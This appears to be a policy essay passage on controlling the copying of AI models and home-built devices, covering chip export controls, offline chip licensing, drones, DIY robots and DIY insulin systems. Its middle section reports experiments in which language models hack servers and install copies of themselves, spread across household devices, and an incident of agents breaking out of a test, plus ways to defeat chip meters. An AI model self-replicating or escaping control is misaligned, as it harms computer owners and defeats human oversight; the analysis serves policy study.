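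The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay caused by the higher prices that Moonshot reportedly faced. Servers priced 350 per cent above the American level cost 4.5 times as much. If hardware were the whole cost of training, that difference would delay a buyer on a fixed budget by about 1.4 years at g = 3, or 10 months at g = 6. The real delay would be shorter, because developers also pay for staff, data and electricity.

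All of this applies only to re-creating a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay for training, and the wait ends that day regardless of the formula's result. Others still need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but many companies own servers with enough memory.

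### Chips that stop without a new key

An export licence does little once a smuggler has the chip. Offline licensing would put a further control inside the chip itself, by making it stop or slow down unless its operator regularly obtains a new digital key. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number and stores in it a code for checking the key provider's signature.
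2. The provider issues a signed key that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain amount of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also rejects old serial numbers, so nobody can reuse a key.
4. A meter in the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles or energy used.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced speed until the operator enters another key.

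A key for 10^21 operations would last about 12 days on a chip running at 10^15 operations a second. The operator could enter it by hand, so the chip would never need an internet connection. A stolen chip would be of little use once its key ran out.

Parts of this system already exist. Many personal computers have Secure Boot, which checks the signature on their basic software before they start. Intel's On Demand service sells licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. Modern AI chips count many of the quantities a meter would need. The complete system for AI chips remains a proposal, and O'Gara and colleagues call research on it "nascent".

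The hardest part is making the meter and the memory resistant to tampering. Most computer security protects an owner from outsiders, but here the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. A company might not try for fear of losing its reputation, but a government that doesn't mind being discovered might spend a great deal on defeating one design, and could then use the same method on every chip of that type. The designers also have yet to work out who would issue the keys and how to manage hundreds of thousands of chips.

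A meter only counts operations, so it cannot distinguish a medical model from a hacking tool. The provider would have to learn the model's purpose another way, for instance by requiring developers to explain a large training run before renewing their keys. Offline licensing would therefore help enforce a decision about who may train a model, but somebody would still have to make that decision.

A related proposal would have servers in known places check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. The delay gives an estimate of the chip's distance from each server, and using several servers narrows down the location. If Nvidia's B300 chips had contained a reliable version of this, officials could have checked whether any were in China without relying on disputed documents. However, an owner who extracted a chip's secret signing key could still fake its replies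 from somewhere else.

### The case in *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives the fullest recent argument for moving control from models to hardware. Most countries cannot train advanced models, but they can adapt open-weight ones without sending their citizens' data abroad. He cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and that 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. If rich countries restrict open weights, he expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and smuggled chips, which are all harder to supervise.

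His alternative has three basic rules for new hardware. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies. The hardware would also have to prove regularly that it was following the rules, and would lose some capability if it did not. An international body, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system.

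The evidence that restrictions drive users elsewhere is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but employers had imposed those bans, which covered public AI services. He also cites the $160 million smuggling case, in which people evaded a control on hardware, the kind of control he recommends. The case supports his claim that people get round restrictions, but weakens his argument that hardware is a better place to apply them.

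Gomes's rule on approved machines would also change what an open model is, because somebody could download a leading model and be unable to run it on their own computer. Yet he says that his rules do not restrict how people deploy models. The rule would be very close to a production licence for replicators, since every working copy would need an approved machine. The technology is far from ready. One prototype that Gomes cites moves protected programs between machines in under a second, but only when they hold up to 16 kilobytes of data, and Kimi K3 is tens of millions of times larger than that.

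A further difficulty is that old chips would keep working for years outside the system. Gomes accepts this and compares it to the gradual phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals. If the world's total computing power doubled each year and every new chip followed the rules, today's chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. That smaller share would matter a lot for training the largest models, but the old chips could still run today's downloaded models as well as they do now.

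### Small models, lawful users and powerful suppliers

Hardware controls do not cover models small enough to run on ordinary devices, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make such models easy to use. Supporters mostly accept this. O'Gara and colleagues want the controls to target only the most capable systems, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Hardware also limits the scale of misuse, because although a fraudster can run one small model at home, running 10,000 copies of a large one still requires a data centre. But small models keep improving, so an ability that needs a data centre this year may need only a desktop computer a few years later.

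These controls burden lawful users, but how much depends on the design. A high threshold spares universities and small firms that rent a few chips. Data centres face more difficulty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that they may have to investigate their customers' customers, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. The exemption for American buyers in the five new countries also gives them an advantage over local rivals. With expiring keys, a fault at the provider could slow down a hospital's computers. Gomes suggests reducing a chip's capability before shutting it off, which would lessen the harm.

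These controls also give a few suppliers more power over everyone else. Nvidia already makes its own rules. Earlier in November, it told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This probably reflects BIS's view that a data centre mainly serving one Chinese company already needs a licence. Nvidia is well placed to enforce such a rule because few data centres can risk losing its chips. But it has a commercial interest in the terms and, unlike an elected government, doesn't answer to voters.

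Keys that expire would make this dependence much greater, because whoever issues them could switch off computers around the world. Gomes cites a warning that even American allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. If they bought from other suppliers, the control would cover less of the market. He proposes that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, that the system should log every action publicly, and that the rules should lapse unless governments renew them. Requiring several approvals would prevent a country from switching off a rival's chips on its own. It would also prevent the United States from using the system alone to cut off a company like Moonshot, which is what it currently wants from its chip controls.

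## AI systems that copy themselves

Export licences and expiring keys depend on people buying or renting a computer to run each new copy of a model. An AI system that copied itself could instead take over somebody else's computer, and it would then be unclear who should hold the production licence.

An AI system copies itself in the strict sense only if it makes a separate working copy without human help and that copy keeps running after someone shuts down the original. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai set similar conditions for their experiments, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

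Many AI products stop short of full self-copying. A coding assistant may start a dozen helpers, but they all stop if the customer closes the account. An agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal) may run on a closed model over the internet. If it copies its instructions to a new machine, the model's developer can still cut off both copies.

An AI system can also break into a computer without copying itself. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes a full escape from breaking out of a test and from breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but in October Sourbut still considered a full escape hypothetical.

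### Copying between servers

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, written for Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33 per cent of its runs, and three others in 0 to 19 per cent. In one trial, a single instruction led to a chain of three copies in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of its runs, but it installed an open model rather than itself because it had no access to its own weights.

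These rates leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Counting refusals as failures lowers the best open model's rate to 27 per cent.

The researchers made the task much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. They gave each target one simple, deliberate weakness, none of the defences a company would normally have, and chips powerful enough to run the model. The models also did not have to find a machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle on the open internet.

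The models were also following instructions. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying by December 2025, although the success rate in its tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Those tests covered separate parts of the task, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model able to do every part might still fail at the whole task.

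Security experts doubted that the Palisade result would carry over to a well-defended network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism, that each new copy would mean sending about 100 gigabytes through a company's network, which would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Both could be right, since a transfer of that size would stand out in an accountant's office but much less in an AI laboratory, which is also more likely to have the right chips. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought ordinary cyberattacks were more urgent.

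### Copying between household devices

Household devices have weak chips, but hardly anyone monitors them. In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether AI could spread through such devices, on equipment including 15 cheap Android television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026). A model with nine billion weights set up AI software on eight of nine types of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the model's success rate at this step rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when it passed notes to its successors.

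Only one of the open-weight models tested, GLM-5.2, completed the full cycle. The Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) says that GLM-5.2 reached all eight test machines in four of five runs. But Anthropic had left the break-in out of the test, and the machines were software imitations of Android devices that let anyone connect.

Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small models that carried their own weights would be able to do so soon afterwards. Gulf News notes that the company's tests did not show AI spreading through real homes.

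By late November, with a month still to go, nobody seems to have reported that the forecast had come true. Outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase that month led to speculation about rogue AI, but officials and the companies had reported no evidence of malicious activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The forecast is about what small models can do, so the lack of an outbreak does not disprove it. Repeating the full test with a small model would be a better check.

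### Who could hold the licence

Developers are the easiest to license, because a regulator could require them to test a model for self-copying before release. Air and colleagues report that in 2026 Anthropic dropped self-copying from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it. A government licence could restore these checks, at least for developers within the regulator's reach. It would come too late for the open-weight models that succeeded in Palisade's tests, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, because they are already public.

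A government could instead license whoever starts the system, much as the United States registers and inspects holders of dangerous germs. Palisade and Anthropic could comply with this rule fairly easily. But the smaller models in Palisade's tests need only one advanced chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and inspectors would have no practical way to find everyone who runs these models.

The owner of the machine that receives the copy is usually a victim. It makes little sense to expect someone who buys a cheap television box to apply for a licence in case a stranger's software breaks into it. The law could require the owner to act after a warning, as the EU does with website hosts that learn of illegal content. For a household, this might mean only unplugging the box or accepting a repair.

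The person who starts the system therefore seems the best candidate for liability, even if licensing them is impractical. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, compares them to the owner of a dog that bites someone. "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue,'" he says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. The comparison is persuasive when one company runs one agent, but less helpful when the agent has copied itself through ten strangers' computers, because the victim of the last copy may be unable to find out where it started.

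Developers should sometimes be liable too, though. If a company sells an agent for office work and knows that it sometimes copies itself elsewhere, it makes little sense to put the whole cost on a customer who had no warning. The person who started the agent might reasonably pay the victim first and then recover some of the money from the developer.

### What the law on computer worms covers

Courts have already dealt with programs that copy themselves. A computer worm, for example, spreads from machine to machine without a person making each copy. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had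 to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage.

This reasoning easily applies to someone who orders an AI system to break into other people's computers and copy itself there. Prosecutors would not need to show that the defendant chose each target or understood how the system got in. Air and colleagues expect criminals and state-backed hackers to want such tools, so the law already covers what may be the more likely danger.

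It fits less well if someone gives an agent a harmless task and the agent copies itself on its own initiative. The person did not intend any break-in, and the agent cannot stand trial. The victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the person failed to take reasonable care. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying its agent behaved unpredictably. That seems right for a firm that gives an agent wide access to the internet, but harsher on a private user who trusted a well-known product.

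A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in mid-November 2026 may clarify how much care the courts expect. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and cites the attack on Hugging Face. Because OpenAI both developed and started the models, the case will not settle who should pay when one party develops a model and another starts it.

### Registering every copy

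Blycha and colleagues also propose a register of AI systems, as part of a scheme they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The register would link each system to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would set out what the system may do, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. Revoking the registration would end the system's authority to act. Their definition of an agent includes any copy that an agent makes of itself, so the scheme would cover those copies too.

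A register could help with the problem of who applies for the licence. If a registered agent copied itself, the law could automatically hold the person behind the original responsible for the copy. That person would then have a good reason to keep the agent contained. A court would also not have to ask whether anyone had authorised the copy.

The scheme's effect on an unregistered copy depends on what the copy needs from other people. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, so that registration becomes a condition of taking part in the economy. A copy that had to open an account or pay for computing power might then be refused, unless it used a false identity. But Anthropic's researchers imagine a "digital slime mold" that lives on poorly secured devices, as reported in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.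 Such a copy would need no account, so being unregistered would not slow it down.

Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents capable of self-copying could contribute to "broad economic instability", and they list participants outside the framework among its limits. A registered agent might also copy its digital credentials when it copies itself. The register would need a way to detect two agents using the same identity, perhaps by tying each credential to a particular machine.

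Registering AI systems in routine use would also be a burden. A company may start and stop thousands of short-lived helpers in a day, each of which arguably counts as an agent. Computers could register them automatically, but the regulator would then have an enormous list and little idea which entries mattered.

### Forbidding copying without approval

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for several absolute limits on AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and assists. Because this limits what a system can do, it would mainly bind developers. Under Palisade's easy conditions, several models that anyone can download already seem to exceed this limit.

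Human approval is also the wrong test for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who orders an AI system to spread has approved every copy in advance, and may have helped make the first. The victim cares whether the owner of the receiving computer agreed, which is the test hacking laws already use. A ban on unapproved copying would add most to existing law when an agent acts on its own, because victims could point to a clear rule that its operator had broken.

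A legal ban would not by itself stop a copy that is already running, but it could give officials clearer authority to delete copies from private machines. There is some precedent for this. In 2021, an American court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without telling the owners beforehand. A similar order could cover AI copies in one country, but a network of household devices would probably extend across many.

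### How fast defenders would have to remove copies

The speed of removal matters because the copies that remain keep multiplying. Suppose that their number doubles every *d* days, and that defenders remove a fraction *r* of them each day. The number stays level when:

(1 − r) × 2^(1/d) = 1, which gives r = 1 − 2^(−1/d)

If copies double every three days, defenders must remove about 21 per cent of them each day to stop the growth. If they double every seven days, removing about 9 per cent a day is enough. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast such copies would multiply in real homes. Anthropic thought the number of copies might take days to double. In its tests, a smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to prepare a new device, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours.

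For comparison, *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that defenders cleared 92 per cent of Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that appeared in 2016, in 14 days. That is about 16.5 per cent of the remaining infections each day. The last column below applies this rate to an imaginary outbreak of 10,000 copies.

| Copies double every | Daily removal needed to stop growth | Copies left after 30 days at the Mirai rate |
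|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21% | About 46,000 |
| 7 days | 9% | About 870 |
| 14 days | 5% | About 200 |

The same effort that nearly ends a slow outbreak would therefore fail against a faster one. The Mirai rate may also be optimistic, because the report uses it to show what internet providers can achieve by isolating infected networks. Some providers would do nothing, and Anthropic's researchers expect networks of AI copies to adapt to defences.

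Removing the copies would be a large job even at a modest scale. Anthropic based its estimate on Kimwolf, a network of about two million hijacked devices, and found that a network of similar size could run about 133,000 copies, or one for every 15 devices. If the copies doubled every three days, keeping their number level would mean removing about 27,000 a day. The 133,000 copies together would have no more computing power than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far below the limit in the November export rule, which would not apply anyway because nobody would be buying or renting the hardware.

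Copies on powerful servers could multiply much faster. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Defenders could hardly keep up by deleting copies one at a time. But suitable servers with weak security are still fairly rare, so the copies might run out of servers to spread to.

Making devices more secure would be easier. Britain already bans default passwords on connected consumer products, and the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will take effect later. Manufacturers and importers are much easier to identify than people who run models at home, and they don't need to know whether an intruder is an AI system or an ordinary worm. But new rules do little for devices already in people's homes. Anthropic used unbranded television boxes with weak security, and many boxes like them will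 probably never receive an update.

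## Drones, robots and insulin systems built for personal use

Regulators can usually reach the companies that make television boxes and other devices. Product law is harder to apply to someone who builds a machine at home, and many laws exempt such people from some or all of a commercial maker's duties. This own-use exemption makes most sense if home builders are few and mainly endanger themselves. Drones, robots and insulin systems fit that description to different degrees. Software controls all three, and anyone can download designs for them.

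### Remote ID for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to carry Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". At least once a second, the drone broadcasts a serial number, its own position and speed, and its operator's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but the FAA generally keeps owners' names private.

The FAA's rule *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) applies to both producers and operators. Since September 2022, only a few exempt groups may produce drones for use in American airspace without built-in Remote ID. The producer must send the FAA a declaration of compliance that lists the drones' serial numbers and the technical method used. It must also pay for regular independent audits, admit inspectors and report defects within 15 days. The FAA can refuse a declaration or later withdraw its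 acceptance. This is close to a production licence, although the FAA relies heavily on the producer's own statements.

The production rule does not apply to a home-built drone, which the FAA defines as one that "an individual built solely for education or recreation". The exemption depends on the builder's purpose, not the number of drones, so it covers a hobbyist who builds 20 racing drones for fun but not a farmer who builds one to survey his crops. Drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are also exempt, whoever makes them.

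The FAA regulates how home-built drones are flown and the broadcast modules they can carry, but not how they are built. A broadcast module is a small transmitter whose producer has filed a declaration. Home builders who attach one must add its serial number to their registration, check before take-off that it works, keep the drone in sight and land as soon as practicable if the signal stops. Otherwise, they can fly without Remote ID inside a recognised area, which only approved clubs and educational institutions can ask the FAA to set up.

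The FAA's 2019 draft of the rule was much stricter on home builders. It would have required drones to also send their data over the internet, and it offered no add-on module. After receiving about 53,000 comments, the FAA dropped the internet requirement and added the module option, which let home-built and older drones fly outside the recognised areas. The FAA estimated that its changes cut the rule's net cost by about 60 per cent, to roughly $27 million a year.

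A module is less useful to the police than built-in equipment. According to *Remote ID Technology for Drones*, a June 2024 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, a module gives the drone's take-off location, whereas built-in equipment can show where the operator is during the flight. An operator who walks away after take-off is therefore harder to find if the drone is home-built.

### How many drones comply

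The best national figures on Remote ID come from the FAA's registers. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, gives figures for April 2025, a year after the FAA's grace period for operators ended. Remote ID equipment was listed in 50 per cent of registrations for commercial and other non-recreational flying (207,665 of 415,095) and 31 per cent of recreational registrations (139,166 of 456,169). About 72,000 of the Remote ID entries were for add-on modules.

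An owner whose registration lists no Remote ID may not have broken the rule, because they may have stopped flying or may fly only in a recognised area. Owners who did list Remote ID may not have it switched on. Still, retired drones and club fields seem unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

A narrower count by the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht suggests that duties on operators work especially badly. In December 2025 he checked 7,459 registrations of drones from four manufacturers he often deals with. Rupprecht Law reports that 4,630 had serial numbers that did not match a declaration for built-in Remote ID, so their owners needed a module. Only 18 of the 4,630 (0.4 per cent) had a registered module. Rupprecht chose the manufacturers and covered only one of the FAA's two registers, so his figures cannot be generalised to all drones.

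Rupprecht thinks many of these owners assumed that the manufacturer had dealt with the rule. He wants the FAA to check for Remote ID before it approves a model for commercial work, since one check would cover every later buyer. This is a good argument for regulating producers where they exist, but it doesn't apply to home-built drones, whose owners are the only people the FAA can hold responsible. Home builders may know the rules better than a farmer who bought a finished product, but nobody seems to have measured their compliance separately.

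Some producers have also fallen short. In March 2024, ASDNews (2024) reported test results from SkySafe, a company that sells drone detection. SkySafe rated Skydio's drones fully ready and found minor issues with those of DJI, the market leader, but judged three other brands non-compliant. One EXO drone had no Remote ID markings or serial number. SkySafe has a commercial interest, and the results are now old, but they show the weakness of a system that starts with producers declaring their own compliance.

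Catching offenders in flight is difficult. ASSURE found that receivers detect Remote ID only within about ten miles, that no national network connects them, and that flights typically last less than 35 minutes. A drone without Remote ID sends no such signal. In February, the FAA (2026) announced fines of between $1,771 and $36,770 for 18 drone operations. All its examples were dangerous or prohibited flights, such as one near firefighting aircraft, and none was for missing Remote ID alone. AVweb's *FAA Tightens Drone Enforcement* reports that a new policy requires legal action when a flight endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or furthers another crime. The FAA is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist who flies over a field without a Remote ID module and without incident.

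That may be a sensible use of the FAA's time. A home-built drone over an empty field harms nobody, and flying it near an airport is illegal whether or not it carries a Remote ID module. Remote ID may be most useful for helping the police distinguish careless owners, whom they can find and warn, from the few who are hiding.

### Small workshops in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how much small workshops can produce. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, hundreds of Ukrainian firms started making cheap drones, many on a small scale, and volunteers assembled others at home from parts bought online. By official counts, the country made around two million drones in 2024.

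A workshop of five people that finished 20 drones a day, 300 days a year, would make 6,000 drones a year. About 330 such workshops would make two million a year. Each could fit in a garage, so an inspector would have no chimney, railway siding or large workforce to look for.

These workshops were not hiding from their own government, which bought most of what they made. Larger companies also contributed. A criminal group would have to buy parts discreetly, without state money or military engineers to test the results. The Ukrainian figures therefore don't reliably predict what illegal workshops would produce, but they do show that a shortage of factories or skilled workers would not stop people from making drones in large numbers.

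Ukraine's drone makers depended heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. When China restricted exports of some drone parts, the makers had to pay more, look for other sellers and make more components themselves, but production kept growing. This suggests that controls on parts can raise costs for a determined buyer, but may also create new suppliers that the controlling country can't restrict.

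### A humanoid robot for $4,312

Building a robot with arms and legs used to require a machine shop, but in 2025 engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, published free plans and software for one that a hobbyist could build with a desktop 3D printer. The robot is 0.8 metres tall, weighs 16 kilograms and runs for about half an hour on a battery. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of its parts as $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China.

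The printer makes the robot's plastic gears and most of its body. Every printed part fits inside a 20-centimetre cube, so a common desktop printer is large enough. Plastic gears are weaker than metal ones, so the team chose a gear shape that spreads the load over many teeth. Printing takes up to a week and assembly about three days. The remaining parts come from online shops such as Amazon and Taobao or ordinary electronics suppliers.

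| Parts | US cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 drone motors | $2,298 | 53% |
| 22 circuit boards that drive the motors | $418 | 10% |
| Small computer | $129 | 3% |
| Printed parts | $276 | 6% |
| Everything else, including bearings, battery and cables | $1,191 | 28% |

The printed parts account for only about 6 per cent of the cost, although they let the builder do without expensive metalworking equipment. Nearly everything else is bought from shops, which could in principle ask for a licence.

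### Motors and processors as control points

Requiring a licence for the motors would mostly burden harmless buyers. The motors look like the best part to control because they are the largest expense and few hobbyists could make their own. But they are ordinary drone motors, available from many sellers in several countries, and a seller cannot tell whether a customer is building a robot, repairing a camera drone or making something dangerous.

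The processors are even less suitable. The robot's walking software can run on its Intel N95, a cheap processor for ordinary small computers. Engineers trained that software in simulation, so anyone who downloads it can skip the training. The motor-driving boards are easy to replace, and Chi and colleagues name three alternatives. Chip controls can target a few expensive products that only data centres need, but a rule covering this robot's computer would cover a large part of the home computer market.

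Stronger robots might be easier to regulate. A robot that can lift an adult needs larger motors, which fewer companies make, and a licence could be required to sell motors above a certain power. That rule would also cover motors for electric vehicles and factory equipment, so sellers would have to ask what each buyer planned to build. A builder might also get round a size limit. The Berkeley team describes an adult-sized version of its design that uses carbon-fibre tubes, also sold online, to lengthen the legs.

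The United States already controls some drone equipment by its origin, regardless of what the buyer will do with it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, keeps a "Covered List" of products that officials consider an unacceptable risk to national security. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components, which prevents new models from getting the approval they need for sale.

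Sellers can also be hard to hold accountable. According to sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026), the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each in July 2026 for ten technology firms that had not answered its inquiries about banned equipment. A company that is little more than a name and an online listing has less reason to reply than a shop with a warehouse and regular customers, and may prefer to close and reopen under another name.

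### Own-use makers under European machinery law

In the European Union, a person who builds a robot for their own use can legally be its manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027, defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a machine and either markets it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, people who make a product for their own use can avoid liability if they keep it out of commerce.

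The builder of a Berkeley robot could therefore have to assess its risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark found on commercial products. For most machines the manufacturer can do this without an outside inspector, so the duty is closer to the FAA's declaration than to a full licence. The regulation exempts machines specially made for research and temporarily used in laboratories, which might cover a university's robot but could not cover one kept at home.

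The own-use rule makes sense for factories, even if it seems odd for a hobby project. Many companies build their own production machines, which can injure workers as badly as machines made for sale. The rule protects people who have to work near a machine and had no say in how it was made. The FAA's exemption for home-built drones avoids most such cases by excluding anything built for business.

Enforcement will probably depend on where the machine is. Labour inspectors visit factories, and an accident at work leads to questions about missing documents, but nobody inspects private homes. For a hobbyist, the regulation would matter mainly if the robot hurt a visitor, because a court might then treat the lack of a risk assessment as evidence of carelessness.

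### Immunity for the maker or limits on the user

Some legal scholars have worried more about discouraging open robots than about controlling them. In his 2011 article *Open Robotics*, the American law professor Ryan Calo distinguished closed robots, which do one job, from open ones, which owners can program and adapt for purposes the manufacturer never imagined. Personal computers had flourished because they were open in this way. But a bad robot program can break someone's arm as well as destroy data, and Calo feared that lawsuits over such injuries would push manufacturers towards closed designs.

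He proposed limited immunity for manufacturers of open robots. An injured person could not sue the manufacturer over harm caused by what the owner or third-party software made the robot do. The manufacturer would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as a battery that caught fire. He compared this with American laws that protect websites from many claims over users' posts, and gun manufacturers from many claims over crimes committed with guns.

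The main difficulty is deciding who caused an accident. Suppose an owner installs a new walking program and the robot falls on a child. The program may have been carelessly written, or the manufacturer may have failed to limit the force in the joints. If the law protects manufacturers whenever somebody else's software was running, they have less reason to fit such limits. The child's family would also have to seek compensation from an owner who may have no insurance.

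Diana Cooper, a lawyer who specialised in robots and drones, put more of the responsibility on users. She proposed a design licence that would leave a robot open enough for others to improve but forbid certain harmful uses. Anyone who passed on the design would have to pass on the restrictions. This is a private licence like Open RAIL-M, and would be just as hard to enforce.

Hardware is also harder to control through a licence, because copyright can cover a robot's drawings and software but usually not a working part such as a gear. Unless a patent covered the gear, somebody could often measure it, draw a new plan and make copies without breaking the original licence. Cooper's proposal therefore seems most useful for companies and universities that want to cooperate on clear terms. Calo's immunity might encourage more companies to sell open robots, but neither proposal would give a government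 a way to stop a dangerous robot.

### How a home-built insulin system works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to replace it day and night. High glucose damages the body over years, while too much insulin can make someone unconscious within hours. In 2013, patients and parents frustrated by the slow arrival of automated treatment formed a community called #WeAreNotWaiting. In 2015, the OpenAPS project began sharing a design for an automated insulin system that people could build themselves.

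As *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains, the system joins a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump in a loop:

1. The sensor, worn on the body, estimates the person's glucose every few minutes.
2. The algorithm, on a phone or small computer, predicts where the glucose level is heading.
3. It instructs the pump to increase, reduce or pause the background supply of insulin.
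4. The next reading shows what happened, and the algorithm adjusts again.

The user still orders extra insulin before meals, so specialists call this a hybrid system.

A simplified version of the calculation has four quantities. *G* is current glucose, *T* is the target, *A* is the number of units of insulin still working in the body, and *S* is how far one unit lowers glucose:

extra insulin = (G − A × S − T) ÷ S

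Suppose someone has a glucose level of 180 milligrams per decilitre, a target of 110, one unit of insulin still active and an *S* of 50. The active insulin should bring the level down to 130, which is 20 above the target, so the system needs to give 0.4 units. If a faulty sensor reported 230, the system would calculate 1.4 units. The extra unit would eventually lower their glucose to about 60, below the usual target range of 70 to 180. Real systems recheck glucose every few minutes and limit the insulin they can give, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

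The main open-source systems mostly use explicit calculations of this kind, with settings for each user and little or no machine learning. A programmer can read the code and work out why the system gave a particular dose, which nobody can do with the billions of weights in a language model. The record of these systems is therefore good evidence about home-built medical devices, but weaker evidence about what would happen if patients altered AI models to treat themselves.

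### Builders and distributors under American law

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell an automated insulin system in the United States. The FDA has not required this permission from patients who build their own. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation* attributes this to the fact that OpenAPS, one such system, is not sold and each user has to build and set up their own.

The community that builds its own insulin systems has been careful not to distribute finished products. Its developers publish code and instructions, and users normally build the app themselves. Someone who sold phones with the app already installed would look much more like an unlicensed distributor. Helping a friend with the setup is a less clear case, though it hardly resembles a business.

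The sensor and the pump are FDA-authorized commercial products, so the home builder adds only the link between them. This gives the pump manufacturer some control over home-built systems. Many early builders used old Medtronic pumps because their radio link accepted commands from other devices. In 2019 Medtronic recalled these pumps over the risk that a hacker could exploit the same weakness. The recall protected ordinary patients but also made pumps suitable for home-built systems scarcer.

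In May 2019 the FDA warned patients and doctors against using unauthorised diabetes devices, whether alone or combined with authorised ones. It had received a report of a patient whose unauthorised software misread the signal from an approved sensor. The software reported glucose values that were too high, so an automated system gave too much insulin, and the patient needed medical treatment for an overdose. The FDA did not forbid people from building systems for themselves.

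One report cannot show how common such accidents are. Device manufacturers have to report serious injuries to the FDA, but home builders do not, and they might be embarrassed to admit a mistake. Requiring home builders to report serious accidents would give regulators better information without stopping anyone from building, although it would be hard to enforce.

### What the trials found

The strongest evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that researchers at four sites tested an open-source algorithm for 24 weeks against a pump and sensor that patients controlled themselves. They assigned 44 of the 97 children and adults to the algorithm and 53 to the comparison group.

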